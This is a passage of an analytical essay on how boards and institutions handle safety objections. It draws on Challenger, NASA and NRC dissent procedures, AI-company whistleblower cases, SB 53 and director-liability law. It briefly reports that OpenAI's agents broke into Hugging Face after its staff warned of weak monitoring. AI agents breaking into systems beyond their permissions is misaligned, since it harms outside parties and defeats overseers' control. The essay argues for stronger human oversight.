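Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever signed it too. By late on 21 November, the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

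Toner gave her reasons in an interview six months later. She said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. They kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. A law firm hired to review the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that the previous board had acted within its powers after a breakdown in trust. By OpenAI's account of that review, the directors had not been worried about the safety of a product or the pace of development, and Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. The firm also criticised them for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry or hearing from Altman.

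The directors had enough votes for the dismissal, but they needed the staff and the main investor to accept it, and they had given neither any evidence. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a share sale that the dismissal endangered, so a fuller explanation might not have changed their minds. If Toner is right about ChatGPT, the directors also had a narrower complaint, that executives were releasing products without telling them. A right to see and approve each release would have let them act on it without dismissing anybody.

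### The Challenger launch decision

Staff usually learn of a danger before directors do, and whether their warning reaches the board depends on the managers in between. Investigators have documented one such case almost minute by minute.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* the next morning. Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in sections and sealed the joints with rubber rings called O-rings. Forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site in Florida to fall well below freezing overnight. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal a joint before hot gas escaped through it. On the coldest earlier launch, with the joints at 53°F (12°C), gas had leaked past some of the rings. In a telephone conference, Robert Lund, Thiokol's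 vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below that temperature.

The NASA managers in charge of the boosters objected. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. The managers also pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C), so cold might not be the cause of the leaks.

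Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. The most senior executive in the room, Jerald Mason, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Thompson went through their evidence again and gave up when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Mason then polled only the managers. When Lund hesitated, Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. All four managers, including Lund, supported the launch, and Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive.

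Boisjoly later testified that the burden of proof had been reversed. NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. Nobody could have proved either claim with the evidence available, so the decision depended on which claim needed proof.

Better use of the records would have helped. The engineers and managers compared only the flights on which the rings had suffered damage, and among those there was no obvious pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300.

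Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, would normally have signed the company's recommendation to launch. He refused, so an executive in Utah signed it and faxed it. McDonald also gave the NASA managers three reasons to postpone: the cold O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. They told him these were not his concern. Nobody told the officials who made the final decision that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

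McDonald refused to sign the document, but that didn't stop the launch because someone else could sign it. His refusal might have stopped the launch if NASA's rules had required that top officials be told of any refusal.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan is kinder to the managers in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argues that they broke no rules and weren't knowingly gambling with lives. Over several years, engineers and managers had seen minor damage to the rings, analysed it and judged it acceptable, until damage that should have alarmed them looked normal. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in those judgements, so their sudden request for a 53°F limit looked inconsistent. If she is right, a company can reverse the burden of proof without anyone intending to, which makes the reversal more worrying.

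The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At one meeting about the shuttle's main engines, Feynman asked three engineers and their manager to write down separately how likely a flight was to fail because of an engine. The engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it and, when pressed, said 1 in 100,000.

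If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight, NASA could have launched one every day and expected to lose one in about 274 years. It had no test results that could support such a figure. Shuttles had completed 24 flights without a loss before *Challenger*, but by the rule of three that shows only that the risk was probably below about 12 per cent. The chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights was 22 per cent if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and about 1 in 4,000 if it was 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. A board can repeat Feynman's exercise in ten minutes by asking engineers and executives to write down their estimates before they talk to each other.

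### Formal routes for dissent at NASA and the nuclear regulator

Seventeen years later, in January 2003, a piece of foam hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and NASA engineers asked for the damage to be photographed in orbit. Managers refused. Accident investigators found that the engineers had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

NASA then gave its engineering and safety staff their own chain of command, separate from the managers who run each project, and set up a formal procedure for dissent. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, accept it with the disagreement on record, or ask a higher-level manager to review it. In a review, the two sides write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, the points they dispute and what each recommends. The next manager up decides and gives reasons, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency.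 The joint document makes it harder for either side to misrepresent the other, which matters when the person at the top has little time to understand the dispute.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the next flight of *Discovery* because more foam might break off. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision for the same reason, and the flight went well. One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right about the risk, but he made the decision himself, in public, and knew their objections.

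Objections had more effect in 2009. Engineers had discovered that a valve had broken on an earlier flight, and nobody knew what a loose fragment might do. After an all-day review in February, managers refused to set a launch date and ordered more tests. *Discovery* flew about a month later. NASA has used this episode in its own training, so it may not be typical of how the agency treats dissent. But the reviewers had raised a question that tests could answer, and managers were willing to wait for the results.

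The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has two main written procedures for staff dissent. An employee who disagrees with a document before the agency issues it can refuse to concur and explain why, and the responsible manager must reply in writing. To challenge a position the agency has already adopted, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. A panel examines the opinion, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the panel's seats. A senior official then decides, and the employee can appeal.

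In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this second procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes from nearby faults. The agency rejected his argument and his appeal the next year, and it may have been right to. Unlike the Thiokol engineers, Peck got a reasoned answer from people outside his own line of management.

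Written procedures for dissent haven't stopped the NRC from reversing the burden of proof. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. Managers let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a thin metal lining to hold back the reactor's cooling water. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC appeared to demand absolute proof of danger before shutting down a plant. In a 2018 study by the agency, some employees who had used the procedures said they had suffered for it, for instance through lower performance ratings. Such complaints are hard to verify, but even mistaken ones can discourage colleagues from using the procedures.

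### Warnings from inside AI companies

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a New York Times report. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response, according to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

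OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated channels for reporting them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). But these two employees had already reached the top executives, so they didn't lack a channel. They raised a question about monitoring and got an answer about the schedule. An executive who has promised a release date is badly placed to judge whether a warning justifies missing it, just as Thiokol's managers were badly placed to refuse their largest customer.

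Later evidence suggests that the employees were right. OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Engineers who design a monitor after an attack know what to look for, so a monitor built in the spring might have done worse. OpenAI wrote to congressman Greg Casar about the incident on 31 August, and Casar and his colleagues later complained that the letter did not mention the warnings.

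According to Alex Turner, Google signed the Pentagon contract without answering his proposals about it, and no one at the company was required to answer them. Google may have had good reasons to reject the proposals, but by his account it gave none before signing.

Other researchers have concluded that they can do more from outside. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and cared more about beating each other than about safety. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit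 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

Amodei's call to slow down followed a few days later, but Pachocki's had come before Coxon resigned, so it's hard to tell how much difference the posts made. Coxon objected to the whole race, and no single executive could have resolved that objection by changing one decision. A resignation also leaves the company with one fewer critic who can see the next set of test results. Hubinger agreed with Coxon but stayed, so he can still object to a particular model.

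### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

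OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations, but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). In a public statement on 9 October, it insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

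The three replied in an open letter to the directors on OpenAI's safety committee and to two other oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking a story about Astra to the press and say that they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their explanations differ:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation as it went along.
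- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says that he coordinated this with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before he shared anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

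OpenAI can reasonably argue that it can't publish the details of a personnel case, and that a company with dangerous models has to know what its staff tell outsiders. Disappearing messages make it impossible to check what staff said, though many people in the industry use them out of habit. The researchers' claim that the rules were unclear also has some support, since companies have seldom had to investigate an attack by their own models. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages or the policies. Both accounts could be true if the researchers, acting in good faith, broke a rule that OpenAI had not previously enforced.

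An employee who sees three safety researchers leave under escort or without a clear reason may decide not to call METR, whatever OpenAI intended. The researchers asked the company to set out rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help honest staff and make real leaks easier to punish. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. So far it hasn't, and in November it invited METR's researchers, among others, to work inside the company.

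Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. The letter came from minority-party members rather than a committee that could compel an answer, so it could put pressure on OpenAI mainly through publicity.

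### What SB 53 protects

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI workers published an open letter asking AI companies to let them raise concerns internally and in public without retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). Part of what they asked for later became law in California's SB 53, which also governs the companies' published safety frameworks.

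SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

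The employee can then report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish the employee for reporting or forbid such reports by contract. If it does, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

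Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on what it is doing in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, but it does not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

These rules would have helped more in some of the 2026 cases than in others. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives wrote to people the law lists as recipients. But they were worried about poor monitoring, which is not obviously a "specific and substantial danger" of 50 casualties. Their complaint would more clearly qualify if the poor monitoring also broke a promise in OpenAI's published framework. The rules don't cover Korbak's conversations with METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company. They don't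 cover posts on X like Coxon's either. Other employment laws may still protect people who raise concerns in these ways.

The deadlines are also too long for a product release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only 27 days after its first warning about the model. An employee who reported a flaw on the first day could have received one update by then, and the directors might not have seen the report until the product had been on sale for two months. A company that wants its board to hear objections before a release needs to set shorter deadlines of its own.

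### When an objection changes a decision

Most of these cases are famous because they ended badly, and companies seldom publicise a launch that an objection stopped, so nobody can calculate how often any arrangement works. But the failures share several causes, and a board can deal with each of them.

Objectors need a way to raise concerns without going through the sponsor, the executive or team that wants the release. At Thiokol, the managers who dealt with the customer could replace the engineers' advice with their own. A company can prevent this by sending any written objection to the safety committee in the objector's own words. The sponsor should get a copy and a chance to add a reply, as at NASA, because an objector can be wrong and a committee that hears only one side is easy to mislead. Directors need to read only the complaints whose authors say the company should not proceed.

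Someone must also be required to answer each objection. This is much less disruptive than giving every objector a veto, which would be unworkable. If 200 people work on the safety of a model that is safe to release, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one objects. The reply should either identify the mistake in the objection or accept the risk, and it should name the person who accepts it. "We have to ship on time" would not be adequate, because it does neither. An executive who has to sign such a reply and send it to directors may decide it is easier to fix the problem.

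The board needs the answer before it votes. Thiokol's engineers had only one evening to argue against the launch. A company could close the safety file a week before the board meets, and postpone the vote by two days if somebody raises a serious objection after that. Using the figures in the worked example on waiting, the delay is worthwhile if studying the objection would catch more than about one dangerous release in 1,000. An opponent could abuse the rule by raising one late objection after another, so the board should allow further delays only for new evidence.

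People need protection after they object, even if they turn out to be wrong. Thiokol took McDonald off his job after he told the commission about the telephone conference. It reversed itself only when members of Congress threatened its contracts, and then put him in charge of redesigning the joints. Few dissenters can expect that kind of help from Congress. Objecting as a group offers some protection, since OpenAI could hardly dismiss all 394 of its employees who, by the three researchers' count, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. But the first person to spot a flaw in a safety case is usually alone or almost alone.

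A board could require its safety committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who has recorded a safety objection in the past year. An employee who expects to lose their job might then file an objection just to be harder to dismiss. The committee can deal with that by applying SB 53's test of whether the company would have dismissed the person anyway. Under this rule, OpenAI's committee would have seen the evidence against Korbak, Wang and Balesni before they left, and could have told the remaining staff that directors uninvolved in the dispute had checked it. Without such assurance, staff may keep their doubts to themselves or take them to reporters, as more than two dozen people did for the Axios article in November.

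## What the law expects of directors who approve, object or abstain

If a release ends in disaster, a court may decide whether the directors, including those who objected or abstained, did their duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Boeing are all Delaware companies, and Boeing's directors faced the best-known recent case about a dangerous product. Delaware judges look closely at how directors informed themselves and oversaw the company, but let them decide almost freely how much risk to take.

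Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the public. Shareholders who think directors have harmed the company can sue them on its behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. People injured by a product normally sue the company rather than its directors.

### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was good for the company. If the shareholders can't rebut this, the court will uphold the decision as long as it had some rational purpose, without considering whether it was wise.

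William Allen, who then headed Delaware's business court, explained in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996) why courts generally don't make directors pay for losses from decisions made in good faith. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a project has an even chance of earning a company $100 million or losing it $50 million. Shareholders should want the project because it is worth $25 million on average, and they can protect themselves against a loss by investing in many companies. A director who owns a thousandth of the company would gain only $100,000 if the project succeeded, but could lose $50 million if it failed and courts held the director liable. Few directors would approve anything risky on those terms.

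This is a good argument about projects that risk shareholders' money. The rule also covers releases that could kill people who own no shares, and there the argument is much weaker, because those people receive none of the company's profits and can't spread the risk.

The presumption fails if directors didn't inform themselves. In September 1980 the board of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, agreed to sell it for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had spoken for 20 minutes. The directors had no valuation of the company and hadn't read the merger agreement. The shares had been trading at about $38, so the price may have been good. But in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court ruled, three to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent, because they had no sound basis for judging whether $55 was enough. The case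 settled for $23.5 million.

A board that approved an irreversible release after 20 minutes of slides would closely resemble Trans Union's. Directors have to consider the important information that is reasonably available, but they don't need to know everything. Under deep uncertainty, they can meet the duty by finding out how little is known and why.

The ruling alarmed directors, and in 1986 Delaware let companies add a clause to their charters that frees directors from paying damages even for gross carelessness. Most large companies have one. The clause doesn't cover disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders who want damages now usually have to prove one of those.

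### Relying on experts

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on an outside adviser, if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the adviser's expertise.

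Shareholders can defeat this defence by showing that the directors didn't rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. The Delaware Supreme Court listed these and other exceptions in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a large severance payment at Disney. Trans Union's directors had tried to use this defence by citing Van Gorkom's talk, but the court refused to count it as a report because he didn't know the main terms of the agreement.

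At an AI company, a director could fairly safely rely on the head of testing for what the tests found. It is less certain that section 141(e) protects a director who relies on that person's opinion about the chance of a catastrophe, or about how much risk is acceptable. It is also unclear whether the section covers a safety report written by an AI system, since it refers only to records, officers, employees, committees and other persons. A board can avoid that question by having a named employee check the report and take responsibility for it.

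### The duty of oversight

Directors can also be liable for a problem they never voted on. In 1996 Allen reviewed the settlement of a suit against the board of Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention.

Shareholders can now win such a case by showing either that the board utterly failed to set up a reporting system or that it had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, they must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and the judge in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) quoted him 25 years later.

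Shareholders who sued directors for failing to oversee their company nearly always lost until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder suit against the directors proceed. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical". Yet the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers had received worrying reports, but the minutes contain no sign that they told the board. Blue Bell had complied with some food regulations, but the court held that this didn't show that the board was overseeing food safety. By the same reasoning, if an AI company files every document required by California or the EU, its board may still not be overseeing safety.

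### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the main claim to go ahead. At that stage a judge has to accept well-supported allegations as true, and the case never went to trial, but the allegations rested partly on board papers that Boeing had been required to hand over.

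According to the ruling, none of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the start of its development and its grounding. An internal body reviewed safety complaints from staff, but it had no way to report to the board. When the directors approved the aircraft in August 2011, none asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design would affect safety, according to three people who were there.

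Managers knew much more than the board. An internal analysis found that a fault in MCAS could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. There is no evidence that anyone told the board about this analysis before the first crash.

Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first wrote to the directors a week after that crash and assured them that the aircraft was safe. The board's first call about the crash was optional. In February 2019 the directors formally postponed any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished theirs or the board saw a need for one. The second crash came the next month. The board did not hear from the executives in charge of engineering and safety at Boeing's airliner division until April.

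Zurn found that the shareholders had a case on both grounds: the board had no system for overseeing safety, and it had ignored the first crash, which it must have known about. But Zurn dismissed the claims against the officers and a claim about Muilenburg's retirement pay. The suit settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. Insurers paid, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing.

Days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality, and he later recalled that another company where he had served began every meeting with product safety. Collins was trying to improve things, but Zurn treated his emails as evidence that the directors had known what they should be doing. The same proposal would have helped the board if Collins had sent it in 2017 and his colleagues had acted on it, which is a reason not to conclude, as a cautious lawyer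 might, that directors should put less in writing.

A later suit over the door plug that blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024 failed in the same Delaware court, as Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports. The board had created a safety committee in 2019, which may have made it harder to argue that the directors had no system for overseeing safety.

### Ignored warnings and considered gambles

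Suppose two AI companies each release a model that their engineers believe has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster. The first board never asked about safety. The second listened to the engineers, commissioned a critical outside review, debated for two days and voted to release, judging that the likely profits justified the risk. The second board's directors would be much less likely to be held liable in a Delaware court, because they had a reporting system, used it and made a business judgment. Many people would still blame them more than the first board, because they knew about the risk.

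The main test of this came after the 2008 financial crisis, when Citigroup shareholders argued that the bank's directors had ignored plain warnings about the mortgage market. The Delaware court dismissed that claim in 2009 because the warnings were about business risk, not wrongdoing inside the bank. If it had ruled otherwise, almost any large loss could have become an oversight case, since someone has usually predicted it.

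The business judgment rule doesn't protect directors who knowingly decide to break the law, even when doing so is profitable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so directors who knowingly let their company ignore its framework would probably lose the protection they would have had for taking the same risk lawfully. Directors therefore have a stronger personal reason to keep a precise promise in the framework than a vague one.

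### Silence, abstention and recorded dissent

Many American states base their company law on the Model Business Corporation Act. Section 8.24(d) of the Act treats a director who attends a meeting as having agreed to whatever the board decides there. A director can avoid this by objecting at the outset to holding the meeting, by having a dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or by giving written notice of it before the meeting ends or immediately afterwards. A director who votes in favour can't use any of these methods later.

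In such a state, a director who says nothing, or who abstains aloud without anyone recording it, has therefore legally approved the release. This rule is separate from how votes are counted, so an unrecorded abstention might make a motion harder to pass and still leave the director sharing responsibility if it passes.

Directors who take no part in decisions can also be held liable. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), Lillian Pritchard was a director of her family's reinsurance brokerage. Her sons took millions of dollars of clients' money and recorded it as loans. Pritchard, who was elderly and ill, knew almost nothing about the business and never read its accounts, which would have revealed the problem. The New Jersey Supreme Court held her estate liable for about $10 million. It said she should have read the accounts, objected and, if her sons carried on, resigned. Because the firm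 was holding other people's money, she might also have had to take legal advice or threaten to sue. The court added that a director who tries to change colleagues' minds and has the dissent recorded will usually escape liability.

Delaware has no general rule like section 8.24(d). Its courts usually don't hold directors liable for decisions they took no part in, but *In re Tri-Star Pictures* (1995) limits this protection. Shareholders had challenged a deal between Tri-Star and Coca-Cola, and some directors asked the court to dismiss the claims against them because they hadn't voted. The court held that not voting doesn't automatically give a director immunity, since the director may have helped bring about the deal in other ways. A chief executive who plans a launch, briefs the board and then abstains could hardly claim to have had no part in the decision.

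Japanese law is stricter about abstentions than the Model Act. Under article 369 of the Companies Act, directors who take part in a board resolution and have no objection recorded in the minutes are presumed to have supported it. Because the article doesn't mention abstentions, a director who abstains would be wise to record an objection as well. Japanese directors can also owe damages for ordinary negligence, without proof of bad faith.

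A recorded objection is also evidence of what the other directors knew. If a director's dissent names a specific fault in the monitoring and the fault later causes harm, the other directors can't easily say that nobody warned them. The dissenter still has a duty of oversight after losing the vote, and should keep asking whether anyone has fixed the fault.

### The Fukushima cases

Boeing's board ignored a crash that had already happened, whereas the executives who ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had only a forecast. Japanese judges have disagreed about whether that forecast was reliable enough to require action.

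In July 2002 a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term assessment of earthquake risk off Japan's Pacific coast. Three earthquakes in 400 years had caused tsunamis in the zone it studied. The assessment put the chance of another such earthquake within 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole zone, according to *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a statement by Japan's Green party (緑の党グリーンズジャパン). The chance was 6 per cent for the stretch off Fukushima, according to *The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit* by Kaido, one of the shareholders' lawyers.

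In 2008 a subsidiary of TEPCO, the plant's owner, used the assessment to estimate that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO's civil engineers proposed countermeasures, but that July an executive, Sakae Muto, decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question first. In the meantime, TEPCO kept the reactors running and did nothing to protect them. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of up to 15 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

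In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives, including Muto, to pay TEPCO about ¥13.3 trillion ($97 billion). On 6 June 2025, the Tokyo High Court cancelled the whole award. By then the shareholders were asking for ¥23.4 trillion, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan.

The District Court considered the assessment reliable because a state body had brought together leading researchers and put their conclusions through three stages of discussion. As Kaido reports, the court found "a certain rationality" in asking for further study, but it faulted the executives for leaving the plant unprotected while the study went on. A seawall would have taken years, but workers could have waterproofed the main buildings and the rooms with important equipment before 2011, as some other Japanese nuclear sites had done.

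The High Court agreed that a nuclear accident could threaten the country itself and that operators must act on the latest knowledge, but it didn't consider the forecast strong enough. Hamabe explains in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that scientists disagreed about the forecast and the government's disaster-planning council hadn't adopted it. The court did not consider the predictions "pressing data" that required immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025).

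The courts therefore disagreed about whether a worse possible outcome lowers the standard of evidence. The District Court held that the scale of the harm obliged executives to guard against even a remote chance of it. The High Court required evidence of a realistic danger, however bad the outcome. A rough calculation favours the District Court's view. A 6 per cent chance over 30 years is about 0.2 per cent a year, or half a per cent between Muto's decision and the disaster. Half a per cent of the ¥13.3 trillion loss is nearly ¥70 billion, about $500 million. Even if only one such earthquake in ten would have flooded the plant, it was worth spending almost ¥7 billion on waterproofing that would have prevented the loss.

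The High Court's defenders can reply that nobody knew the size of the loss beforehand, and that executives couldn't possibly act on every alarming forecast. The earthquake was also far stronger than those in the assessment. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, largely because a seawall built to the 2008 estimate probably wouldn't have stopped the actual tsunami. But that reasoning about seawalls doesn't answer the District Court's point about waterproofing.

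The strength of forecast needed to justify a precaution should also depend on how burdensome the precaution is. A forecast that is too weak to justify closing a power station can still be strong enough to justify installing watertight doors. According to Kaido, the criminal court that acquitted three of the executives in 2019 considered only whether the assessment justified shutting down the reactors. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two who were still alive. 前田 (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, considers this the expected result under Japanese case law.

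Hamabe, a law professor, prefers the District Court's approach and argues that the executives sought out experts whose opinions would justify delay. He also reports that the High Court suggested holding current directors liable if something similar happened again. That warning may deter a second nuclear accident, but it does little to help with a technology whose first catastrophe can't be undone. The shareholders have appealed to the Supreme Court, which seems not to have ruled yet.

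The case also shows that commissioning a study is not a cautious choice if the risky activity continues in the meantime. Studying an unreleased product for another year keeps the public safe for that year, but Fukushima's reactors were already running, so the public was exposed for as long as the study lasted. An AI company that investigates a warning while its staff keep using the model is in the same position, and needs an interim safeguard comparable to waterproofing, such as cutting the model's internet access.

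Shareholders in Japan have also tried to stop directors before an accident. Article 360 of the Companies Act lets them ask a court to forbid an unlawful act that threatens the company with irreparable damage. Shareholders of Hokuriku Electric Power used it to try to prevent the restart of the Shika nuclear plant but lost, according to another judgment from the Courts of Japan.

### Public benefit corporations

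A director of an ordinary Delaware company can vote to delay a release for the public's sake, but must be able to explain how the delay serves the shareholders, for instance by protecting the company's reputation. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should also consider the harm the company does to its shareholders' other investments. The Delaware court disagreed, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that particular company.

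Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance shareholders' interests with the public's, although on safety questions OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. Delaware law makes the balancing duty easy to satisfy. The decision has to be informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. This test is very close to the business judgment rule. It gives strong protection both to a board that gives up a billion dollars of revenue to run more tests and to one that considers the danger and releases the technology anyway.

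Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $500 billion valuation that OpenAI reached in October 2025, 2 per cent would have cost $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation owns enough to sue, but it can replace the directors instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have some power over OpenAI because they supervise the Foundation as a charity.

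Now that Anthropic is listed, anyone with $2 million of its shares meets the threshold to sue, and smaller shareholders can pool their holdings to reach it. Most shareholders profit from releases, so few have much reason to sue for more caution, though a campaign group could buy enough shares to try. People harmed by a dangerous model would have no right to sue under this law.

### The November 2026 suit and claims over AI

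People who don't own shares in a company have to sue under another law. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked a San Francisco court to freeze development of the most advanced models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new models.

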